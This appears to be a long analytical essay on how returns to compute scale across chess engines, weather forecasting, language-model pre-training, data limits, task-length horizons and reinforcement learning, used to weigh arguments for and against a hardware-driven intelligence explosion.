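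A system that scales poorly can still cross the range of ability that matters if that range is narrow. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a hobbyist's experiment with more than 110,000 games, found that Stockfish needs fewer than 1,000 positions per move to beat a good club player and fewer than 100,000 to beat a program on a par with the best humans. Around a hundred times more compute, with no new software, seems to close most of the gap between a strong amateur and a world champion.

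### Draws and the engines of the 2020s

At the top of the scale, extra search adds little to an engine's rating. The website rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* tests two engines from 2021 at different thinking times. Over four doublings, from one second to sixteen, Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27 points, and Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34. At the last doubling, the odds implied by the ratings grew as thinking time to the power of about 0.2 for Stockfish and 0.3 for Komodo. The site calls these ratings imaginary because they come from self-play, and the uneven gains for Stockfish suggest a fair amount of noise. Alsakka (2026), in *Parameters, data, search, and latency in a small chess evaluator*, reports two apparent results that turned out to be measurement noise when he repeated the tests with paired comparisons.

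*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a newer engine that evaluates positions with a neural network. It plays at 1,658 points without any search and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. That figure may slightly understate the value of search, because the engine also examined more positions in parallel at the highest setting. A smaller network trained to imitate the large one gained 176 points from the same increase. It still reached only 2,873 with 100,000 searches, while the large network reached 3,114 with 10,000.

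Blass (2026) claimed in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the best chess engines now gain almost nothing from a doubling of speed, compared with 70 Elo points in the past, but gave no data. In *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling*, Cscuile (2018) measured gains of one to seven Elo points per doubling for the neural engine Leela Chess Zero once it searched more than 400,000 positions per move.

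Part of this flattening comes from draws. If one engine wins 10 games out of 100 against another and draws the rest, it scores 55%, which the formula turns into a lead of just 35 points. Stockfish's developers reported that version 17.1 gained up to 20 points over the previous version, and 20 points correspond to odds of only 1.12 to 1. Yet the new version won nearly twice as many game pairs as it lost, where a pair is the same opening played twice with the colours swapped.

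Draws don't fully explain the shrinking benefit of doubling the search. As Houdini 3 got more time, the ratio of wins to losses also seemed to fall, so the side with twice the search had a smaller edge even in decisive games. Laskos had expected that ratio to stay constant and only the share of draws to rise.

How much of this carries over to other work depends on whether the limit comes from the search or from the game itself. Two chess players who hardly make mistakes will draw however fast their computers are. A participant in Blass's discussion suggested that engines would gain more from speed on a larger board or under rules without draws. Designing chips or trading shares may also have a ceiling, but we can't infer where it would be from the drawing margin in chess.

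### Five fields with falling returns

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more economically important fields. They collected records of performance and computing power for chess programs, Go programs, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains |
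|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in temperature forecasts 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 per forecast length | about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Proteins | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that find oil | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

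In all five fields, performance rose linearly while compute rose exponentially. When Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws instead, the exponents ranged from 0.02 for the longest-range weather forecasts to 0.11 for oil. Compute was still the main source of progress in most of these fields because it grew so fast, by 38% a year in chess and 95% in Go.

The exponent of 0.05 for chess describes how the Elo rating grows with compute. It is arbitrary because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower it without changing a single game. If we measure chess strength in odds instead, a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6. The odds then double with about three times the compute, whereas the reinvesting firm with an exponent of 0.05 needed a million times the compute for each doubling of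 capability.

The unit of measurement is less of a problem in weather forecasting, because a degree of error is the same size at every level of accuracy. There is also a simple physical reason why better forecasts need so much more computation. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each affects its neighbours, so halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. On the fitted line, that reduces the error by about 0.3 degrees. The US weather agency NOAA increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, and the error in its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. If the line continued, another billionfold increase would bring the error to zero, which is implausible, so the returns will presumably get worse.

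The oil figures are the least reliable. The fit uses only BP, because Thompson and colleagues had too few data for two other companies and distrusted the data for a third. It also assumes that finding oil gets harder by 14 percentage points a year as the easy fields run out. On the fitted line, growth in BP's computing power added about ten points a year. A regression can barely separate the effects of compute and difficulty when both rise steadily with time, so neither number is very reliable.

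The same difficulty affects the whole study in a milder form. Better programs usually ran on faster machines, so a line through the best systems of each year includes the effect of better software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this by counting the algorithm changes needed to harness computing power as part of its contribution. To support their claim that more computing power causes better results, they point to experiments in the fields they study. For instance, NOAA can let a calculation run for two hours instead of the usual one-hour limit and see whether the forecast improves. Because such tests hold the software fixed, they show that more compute helps, but they don't show that the fitted slope correctly measures how much.

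The protein figures show how much software can distort the slope. Of around 200 papers, only five gave enough information to estimate the compute, and two of them describe DeepMind's neural networks AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 was a redesign of AlphaFold 1, not a larger copy, and the compute figure for AlphaFold 1 is a guess based on a similar program. The gain of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in compute is therefore weak evidence of what more chips would have done for any one of the five programs.

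Weather forecasting has since gone through a similar change. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on about four decades of past weather. It produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single machine, and on most measures its errors are smaller than those of the leading European simulation. Training it takes compute and decades of data, but each forecast then takes far less compute than the simulation does. NOAA's historical curve shows how much compute finer simulation takes, and a system confined to simulation would still need that much.

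### Old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones

Running programs from one decade on computers from another separates the effects of software and hardware more cleanly. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 chips built for chess and examined 200 million positions a second. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how little hardware a modern program would need to play at Kasparov's level. He ran 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish 8, older engines and versions of Stockfish limited to searching fewer positions, then converted the search limits into the speeds of old processors.

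Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 points when running at about 68 million instructions a second. An Intel 486 processor from 1994 could run 70 million. By this estimate, a desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. Hippke didn't test on a 486 and gave the program more memory than a 486 machine would have had, but he put the error in the compute estimates below 50%, which is small next to a gap of two to three orders of magnitude. This is an example of a hardware overhang, in which existing hardware far exceeds what a newly found method needs.

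On a processor from the 1990s, the neural engine Leela Chess Zero needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points, and some older machines couldn't have run its network at all. Neural engines run best on graphics chips, so how their strength scales depends on the kind of hardware as well as the amount.

The reverse experiment bears more directly on what compute alone can do. Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, on a modern server, where it could search about 200 times as many positions per move as on its original Pentium. It played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on equal hardware, drawing 18 and losing the rest.

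From those results, Hippke estimated that the faster hardware had raised Rebel from 2,415 points to 2,689, which accounted for 23% of the gap to Stockfish 13. That is 120 points per tenfold increase in compute, half of what Thompson and colleagues found for chess as a whole. Some of that difference may come from the ratings, because Rebel's starting figure is from a 1996 list and Stockfish's is from a modern one. A comparison that doesn't use ratings also shows a large advantage for Stockfish's software. Rebel had to search 16 million positions per move to play level with Stockfish 13 searching 20,000, or 800 times as many.

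Grace gave hardware a larger share. She estimated that it produced about half of all progress in chess and Go, though she called the chess estimates very noisy. Across the six fields she studied, algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. The shares can differ widely even within physics. Between 1970 and 1995, simulations of magnetic materials gained about a thousandfold from faster computers and another ten-millionfold from better methods. However, Grace warned that people tend to report the most impressive examples of progress.

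Hippke's and Grace's figures conflict less than they seem to. In Hippke's tests, hardware accounted for about half the gain over ten years and less than a quarter over twenty-five. Its share falls over longer periods because a fixed program gains less from each successive doubling of compute, while newer software plays better on the same hardware. Hippke concluded that no single percentage can describe hardware's share. A system that can't change its software has worse prospects than any of these percentages suggest. Rebel was still 941 points behind Stockfish 13 after a 200-fold increase in compute. At 120 points per tenfold increase, it would need nearly eight more tenfold increases to catch up, and more than that if its gains kept shrinking.

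### Thorstad's argument from sublinear returns

Thorstad uses Thompson and colleagues' figures to help argue against an intelligence explosion. He argues that exponential growth in computing capacity has produced at best linear gains in performance on almost any metric. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require compute to grow faster than exponentially, and an explosion would require still more. He anticipates the objection that Elo points and forecast errors are poor measures of intelligence. In reply, he invites critics to propose a metric that has grown exponentially, and he thinks nobody has offered a plausible one.

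One candidate measure of intelligence in the chess data is the odds of winning, which grow as a power of compute and so rise exponentially whenever compute does. Thorstad could reasonably answer that nobody thinks Stockfish 18 is 230 times as intelligent as its first version. But nobody has shown that an Elo point is a unit of intelligence either, so the data alone can't establish that linear Elo gains are linear gains in intelligence. In both units, the returns are less than proportional to compute, at least for engines with plenty of it.

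His premise is probably too generous to an explosion from hardware alone, because the historical trends combine faster machines with better programs. Experiments with fixed software mostly found smaller gains. Rebel gained half the historical 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the measured engines of the 2020s gained about 95 to 180. Houdini 3 is the exception, since even its last doubling brought slightly more than the historical trend.

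Thorstad's conclusion is less secure, because he infers growth directly from the performance curve. In the reinvesting firm, capability grew exponentially even with logarithmic returns, because every chip earned money. Someone who had tested Houdini 3 only at a few thousand positions per move could have made the opposite error. They would have found very large returns and might have predicted an explosion that later doublings couldn't sustain. Thorstad argues that Chalmers relied on a single favourable point in the history of computing, but the same criticism applies equally to a straight line fitted through some sixty years of chess.

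### What brain size can show

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) uses human evolution to argue against the view that most interesting tasks require exponentially more computing power for linear gains, so that self-improvement soon runs out. He calls this view the "intelligence fizzle". He points out that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. In some five million years, our ancestors went from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain much smaller than ours, to building computers, without a hundredfold increase in brain tissue.

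He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If a mutation made neural tissue more efficient, a smaller brain could do the same thinking. Natural selection should then shrink the brain and free energy for other uses, such as the immune system, if further thinking were worth little or additional neurons added little to it. But our ancestors' brains grew, so additional neurons must have added considerably to their thinking, and the additional thinking must have given them a considerable advantage.

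The fourfold growth in brain size from *Australopithecus* to humans is good evidence against the claim that every gain in intelligence takes an exponential increase in hardware, regardless of software. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of hardware alone. Yudkowsky argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, the change should have taken far less time. He concludes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees almost certainly lies in better algorithms. Those algorithms also made extra brain tissue more valuable, so the fourfold growth doesn't show what the tissue would have achieved without them.

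Comparisons among living people, or between humans and Neanderthals or chimpanzees, don't yield an exponent for how intelligence scales with brain size. Brain size has a correlation of about 0.3 with measured IQ, but childhood nutrition and disease could affect both. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Difficult births might limit head size, in which case selection would have stopped enlarging the brain even if more tissue still brought large gains. Yudkowsky also grants that much of what separates us from chimpanzees could come from language and large populations, which let knowledge build up over generations.

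Yudkowsky considers an explosion from hardware alone and compares it to the first nuclear reactor. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split others, and the reaction sustains itself once each generation of neutrons is at least as large as the last. Enrico Fermi and his team reached that point in 1942 by stacking more layers of the same uranium bricks. A larger pile gives each neutron more atoms to hit before it escapes. An AI design might likewise fizzle at first but start an intelligence explosion if somebody ran it on a hundred thousand times as much hardware. Yudkowsky thought this was possible but saw very little way to estimate its probability.

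The loop gain in the compute loop corresponds to the number of new neutrons per neutron in Fermi's pile, but the chess engines show the gain falling as compute grows. Each brick brought the pile closer to the threshold, while each doubling of search improved Houdini 3's odds by less, from 2.5 doublings of the odds down to about two thirds of one. An AI with fixed software would behave like the pile only if its returns on a task grew with scale, or if a market rewarded each further gain more than the last.

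## How the return on training compute depends on the architecture

Chess engines turn compute into playing strength while they search. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, also turns compute into ability during training. Researchers have measured that return in unusual detail, and it is poor by most metrics. Its size depends on the model's architecture, meaning how its neural network processes information, and on how much training text is available.

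### Test loss and Ord's paradox

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, the model gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. Test loss is the average loss over text the model didn't train on, and lower is better. A loss of 6 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 0.25%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

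In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that test loss falls as a power of training compute, and likewise of the amount of data and the number of parameters (the values a network learns). These relations became known as scaling laws and led several AI companies to spend heavily on larger models.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the same laws show very poor returns. On OpenAI's graph, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times more compute. Ord defined accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. Accuracy then grows as compute to the power 0.05, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that steeply.

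OpenAI's curve has an exponent of 0.05, the same as the reinvesting firm's, so it describes a real system with returns that poor. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. On Ord's measure, the power law predicts that each step raises accuracy by only 24%, yet users noticed a large improvement both times.

Ord doesn't think the companies were foolish, because they had room to increase their spending by a factor of thousands, and the value of a system may rise much faster than its accuracy. He in effect describes a compute loop, in which each system earns enough to pay for the next training run until power, chips or data run out.

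### The floor under the loss

Accuracy in Ord's sense has a ceiling, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Several different words could reasonably come next in most sentences. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind allowed for this in *Training compute-optimal large language models* (2022), a study better known by the name of its main model, Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the formula as

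*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its data become. The other two terms together are the reducible loss. If the developer divides the compute between parameters and data in the best way, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.154.

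| Training compute (FLOP) | Total loss | Ord's accuracy (1/loss) | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 10^26 | 1.80 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Over this millionfold increase in compute, accuracy rises by 45%, and no amount of compute can raise it past 0.59. The reducible loss, which is the total loss minus the irreducible loss, falls to about an eighth of its starting value. Ord noticed that Chinchilla's curve bends on logarithmic axes and concluded that its scaling was even worse than a power law, which is true of the total loss. But the reducible loss follows a power law with an exponent three times as large as OpenAI's, so halving it takes about 90 times as much compute instead of a million times as much.

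The disagreement is about units, as it was with Elo points and odds. The reducible loss is the better measure of how much a model still has to learn, but it doesn't show how useful that learning would be. A model could remove the last hundredth of a unit by learning harder reasoning or rarer trivia.

### A better constant or a better exponent

New software can improve a scaling curve in two ways. It can improve the constant, so that a model needs, say, a tenth of the compute to reach the same performance at every scale. It can also improve the exponent, so that each further increase in compute raises performance more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that on a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, the first change moves the line sideways and the second makes it steeper.

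| System | Accuracy at the starting compute | Accuracy with a million times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original, exponent 0.05 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Ten times as efficient, exponent 0.05 | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| Original constant, exponent 0.10 | 1 | 4.0 |

Increasing the constant tenfold raises accuracy by 12%, both before and after a millionfold increase in compute. The higher exponent makes no difference at first, but with it the millionfold increase raises accuracy fourfold instead of twofold.

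Whether the compute loop accelerates also depends on the exponent, *a*. Suppose that a system rents all its compute and that its income grows as accuracy to the power *m*. Doubling its compute then multiplies its income by 2^(*am*), so the loop gain is *a* times *m*. A better constant gives the system a one-time gain but doesn't change this product. For the loop to accelerate, a 1% gain in accuracy must raise income by over 22% when *a* is 0.05, and by over 10% when *a* is 0.10.

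Ord claimed that algorithmic progress had improved only the constant, reducing the compute needed for a given quality by a factor of about three each year. If so, a system that starts the compute loop with today's software would scale no better than its predecessors. Experiments with older architectures suggest that his claim holds for most improvements but not for the most important one.

### From LSTMs to transformers

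Before 2018, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a compressed memory of it. The transformer, which replaced it, can look back directly at any earlier token within its context. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers gain more than LSTMs from additional parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the transformers' use of long contexts. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) also cites a comparison by Yi Tay and colleagues (2022), who trained a range of architectures under matched conditions. The scaling curves differed, and some crossed, so the best architecture at one size wasn't always the best at another.

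Gundlach and colleagues compared how loss falls with training compute in LSTMs and transformers. They trained small models of both kinds, with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, on the same text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. They also trained a third series of models using a "retro" transformer, which reversed four refinements made since 2017.

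| Architecture | Exponent for the reducible loss | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

An LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to cut its reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5, while a modern transformer needs 27 times as much. The LSTM takes 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By contrast, the refinements between the retro and the modern transformer hardly changed the exponent.

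None of these exponents is close to Chinchilla's 0.154, although Chinchilla is a transformer too. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann's group used different data and split text into tokens differently. Exponents are therefore comparable within a study but not necessarily between studies.

When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, a modern recipe was 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounted for a factor of 352. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated a much smaller effect. They found that the transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, which was 20% of the gains from algorithms over nine years when measured in logarithms. But they warned that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier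 to use large amounts of compute.

The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the difference in slope, because the experiments ended about five orders of magnitude below the compute of 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves still passing through the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTMs' exponent.

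If the slopes do differ, some of what looks like progress in software is an effect of growing compute. A company could train the same transformer recipe on more compute every year and invent nothing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at historical rates of compute growth, its efficiency would still rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar point with figures from an earlier version of the study, in which algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 if training compute grew as it actually did, but only 155 times as efficient if it stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

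A system that can only add compute could therefore make gains that historians of AI would normally credit to algorithms, but only if it started with an architecture that scales well. If it started as an LSTM, it would fall further behind better-scaling systems as they all added compute.

### Whether a transformer's exponent can still change

Liu and Gore (2026) propose in *Neural Scaling Universality* that today's transformers all share the same exponents because the exponents come from general features of how such networks learn. They identify three sources of reducible loss.

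The first is incomplete training. As a model's predictions become more confident, each example corrects it less, and Liu and Gore find that this part of the loss falls in proportion to training time to the power −1/3. In ordinary training, every step uses new text, so the amount of data can serve as the measure of training time.

The second part depends on the network's width, the number of values, or dimensions, it uses to represent each token. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another, and the resulting loss is inversely proportional to width. The third part depends on depth, the number of layers that process each token in turn. Many layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, and the resulting loss is inversely proportional to depth.

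The number of parameters, *N*, grows as width squared times depth. If a larger model keeps the same proportions, its width and depth each grow as *N*^(1/3), so the losses from limited width and limited depth both fall as *N*^(−1/3). The loss from incomplete training falls as *D*^(−1/3). Since compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, the best plan increases *N* and *D* each as the square root of compute, and the reducible loss falls as *C*^(−1/6). Halving it takes 64 times the compute, whatever the details of the architecture. Better designs and data can improve only the constants.

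Liu and Gore call this a hypothesis, though it fits published results from three families of models. Chen and colleagues studied the same question by altering the architecture, and found that the exponent changed. One alteration, a small one, was to have the network rescale its internal signal between groups of layers and add back an early representation of the text, so that the deeper layers have more effect. The other was to grow the network during training, by starting with fewer layers and adding copies of the middle ones partway through.

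Chen and colleagues trained each design at a series of sizes and estimated how many times as much compute a standard transformer would need to reach the same loss. With the small change alone, this multiple rose from 1.12 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.25 at 10^20. With both changes, it rose from 1.30 to 1.55. The multiples would have stayed the same if only the constant had improved. A larger model with both changes, trained on 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, did slightly better than its curve predicted. They project that the multiple will reach 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP, roughly the budget of a modern training run.

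Their result contradicts a strict reading of Liu and Gore's hypothesis, but only slightly. A multiple that grows from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute implies an exponent about 4% higher than the standard transformer's. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in four models, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.37, so a difference of 4% could easily be missed. For comparison, the transformer's exponent in Gundlach's experiments was 39% higher than the LSTM's.

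Poor tuning can also hide a difference this small. When Chen and colleagues trained the modified network with settings tuned for the standard transformer, its better exponent disappeared. Many earlier studies that found no change in the exponent may have missed one for the same reason. Others may have found a change only because the new design was tuned more carefully than the old one.

Mixture-of-experts models may be a bigger exception. These networks contain many specialised parts but use only a few for each token, so they can have far more parameters without a proportional increase in computation. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design cuts compute by a constant factor of two. Forethought cites two studies that found much larger savings, one sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and the other twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the saving grows with scale. The two estimates differ too much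 to establish a new scaling exponent, but both conflict with Liu and Gore's prediction that the design shouldn't change the exponent.

### When compute grows and text does not

All these exponents depend on the supply of text growing with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer should increase parameters and data in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Since compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a training run of 10^25 FLOP then needs about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. A run with a hundred times the compute needs ten times as much text, and one with a million times the compute needs a thousand times as much, or 5,800 trillion tokens.

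Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended putting most extra compute into parameters and growing data only as *C*^0.27. Under that rule, the shortage of data eventually dominates the loss in Hoffmann's formula, and the exponent falls to 0.076, about half of what the same architecture achieves with enough text. The harm is small at first but grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for the leading models of 2023, correcting the division was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

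The extreme case is a system that acquires chips but no new text. Suppose it starts from the run of 10^25 FLOP above, where the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.161. If data grows along with compute, a tenfold increase in compute lowers this loss to 0.114. If the data stays the same, the term 410.7/*D*^0.28 stays at 0.110, and even an infinitely large model can't bring the loss below that. The scaling curve then goes flat whatever unit is used, and unlimited compute with the old text lowers the loss hardly more than a tenfold increase in compute with new text.

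Hoffmann's formula assumes that the model trains on each text only once. A developer could train on the same text several times, and Liu and Gore think this may work better than the usual worries about data suggest. They think the number of steps limits training, and the text only has to be good and varied enough to guide those steps.

Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens. As they made the models larger, the test loss first fell and then rose, because larger models began to memorise their training text. Running the same layers several times for each token helped, since it adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise. The best number of runs through the layers rose from about one to about seven as compute increased. Models that ran their layers more times matched the best result of carefully tuned larger models with 2.2 times less compute.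 How well a system copes with a fixed supply of text therefore depends partly on its architecture. The largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how far such gains continue as models grow.

Better text can also substitute for more text, though improving it takes more than compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer collections reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. They expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and selecting from it again can bring only limited gains.

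Text that the model writes for itself might get around the problem, but Patel and Han didn't test this and call it a crucial open question. Using such text would count as adding compute alone if the procedure for generating it stayed the same. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a different shortage: recorded examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a lack of data would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. That conclusion may not extend to a system whose training method can't change, because such a system has fewer ways to make do with the data it has.

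### From loss to the length of a task

A lower loss helps the compute loop only if it lets the system do more valuable work. The time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, is closer to measuring the value of that work than loss is. It is the time a skilled person would take to do software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite a doubling time of seven months between 2019 and 2025, or growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Growth has since become faster, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or about eightfold growth a year.

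A rough calculation shows how much this differs from Ord's measure. Suppose effective compute, which counts better software as well as more hardware, grew 15- to 30-fold a year while the horizon grew eightfold. If the horizon is a power of effective compute, the exponent is between 0.6 (log 8 / log 30) and 0.8 (log 8 / log 15). Doubling the task length would then take about two and a half to three times the effective compute.

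This is only an illustration, and its weakest part is the growth of effective compute. Hardware used in training has grown about fourfold a year. Estimates of software progress vary much more. Epoch AI's review gives a guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the truth is between twofold and fiftyfold. That range alone allows an exponent from 0.4 to 1.

Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret. Researchers often infer software efficiency from benchmark scores, so effective compute partly reflects the ability it is supposed to explain. Any two quantities that grow steadily will also seem related. Over the same period, companies added reinforcement learning, let models reason longer before answering, and improved the tools around them. Estimates of training compute capture little of this. The time-horizon measure is also nearing its limit, as METR warned in *Task-Completion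 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

Whitfill and colleagues avoided several of these problems by comparing models within the same family. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same methods. The time horizon grew as training compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon took 4.6 times the compute. The evidence is thin, with 30 data points from only two families. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

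They used this exponent to divide the growth of the horizon between hardware and software. They estimated that better software had multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year (95% interval: 2 to 37). Hardware grew at a similar rate, so each accounts for roughly half of the growth. If software had stayed the same while training compute grew fourfold a year, the horizon would have grown about 1.9-fold a year, doubling every 13 months.

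The recent eightfold growth doesn't fit these figures well. At an exponent of 0.45, effective compute would have to grow nearly a hundredfold a year, with software contributing a factor of about 24. That factor is within the interval but far above the central estimate. Software may have improved much faster than before, or recent models may have benefited from compute that the comparison of older families doesn't count.

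The compute loop looks much more favourable when progress is measured by task length instead of accuracy. A system that rents all its compute and scales like these two families has a loop gain above one if its income rises more than 4.6-fold each time the length of the tasks it can do doubles. On Ord's measure, income had to rise a millionfold for each doubling. But the figure of 4.6 may be too optimistic for larger systems. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the exponent to change with compute, the best-fitting exponent fell as models grew. This is weak evidence, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. If the decline is real, each doubling of task length will take a larger multiple of compute than the last.

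## Spending more compute on reinforcement learning and on each answer

A language model's developer can keep spending compute after pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. One way is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The finished model can also use more inference compute, either by reasoning longer before it answers or by attempting the same problem many times. The exponents for pre-training don't predict how much RL or inference compute will help, so a system that gains little from more text might still gain a lot from either.

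### One verdict for a whole attempt

To learn reasoning through RL, a model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, and then gives an answer. A program checks the answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model gets only one result for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, whereas in pre-training it gets a correction at every token. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from RL as from pre-training.

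Hard problems make this worse, because a model that fails every attempt at a problem has no success to compare with the failures and so learns nothing from it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model attempted each maths problem 16 times in a batch. If the model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, all 16 fail 85% of the time. At a 0.01% chance, that rises to more than 99.8%.

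### Ord's comparison of practice and longer reasoning

Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. They show how o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, changed as OpenAI increased either RL or inference compute about a hundredfold. A graph from the launch of a later model, o3, extends the RL curve to a 10,000-fold increase in compute, using another version of the test. The odds and exponents below are calculated from the scores that Ord read off the graphs.

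| Compute that grew | Increase | AIME score | Factor by which the odds improve | Scaling exponent of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 16 | 0.60 |
| RL, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 4 | 0.30 |
| RL, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 21 | 0.33 |

The scaling exponent for longer reasoning is about the same as it was historically for chess programs, and the exponent for reinforcement learning (RL) is about half that. RL compute therefore has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

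According to Ord, RL helps mostly by making longer reasoning useful. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. When their answers were the same length, Sonnet 3.7 scored only slightly higher. Most of the improvement came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

Ord also estimated how much more RL compute would match a step such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two earlier studies equated such a step with using about 1,000 times as much inference compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it would need about a million times as much compute. This estimate relies on several rough conversions, and Ord calls it an educated guess.

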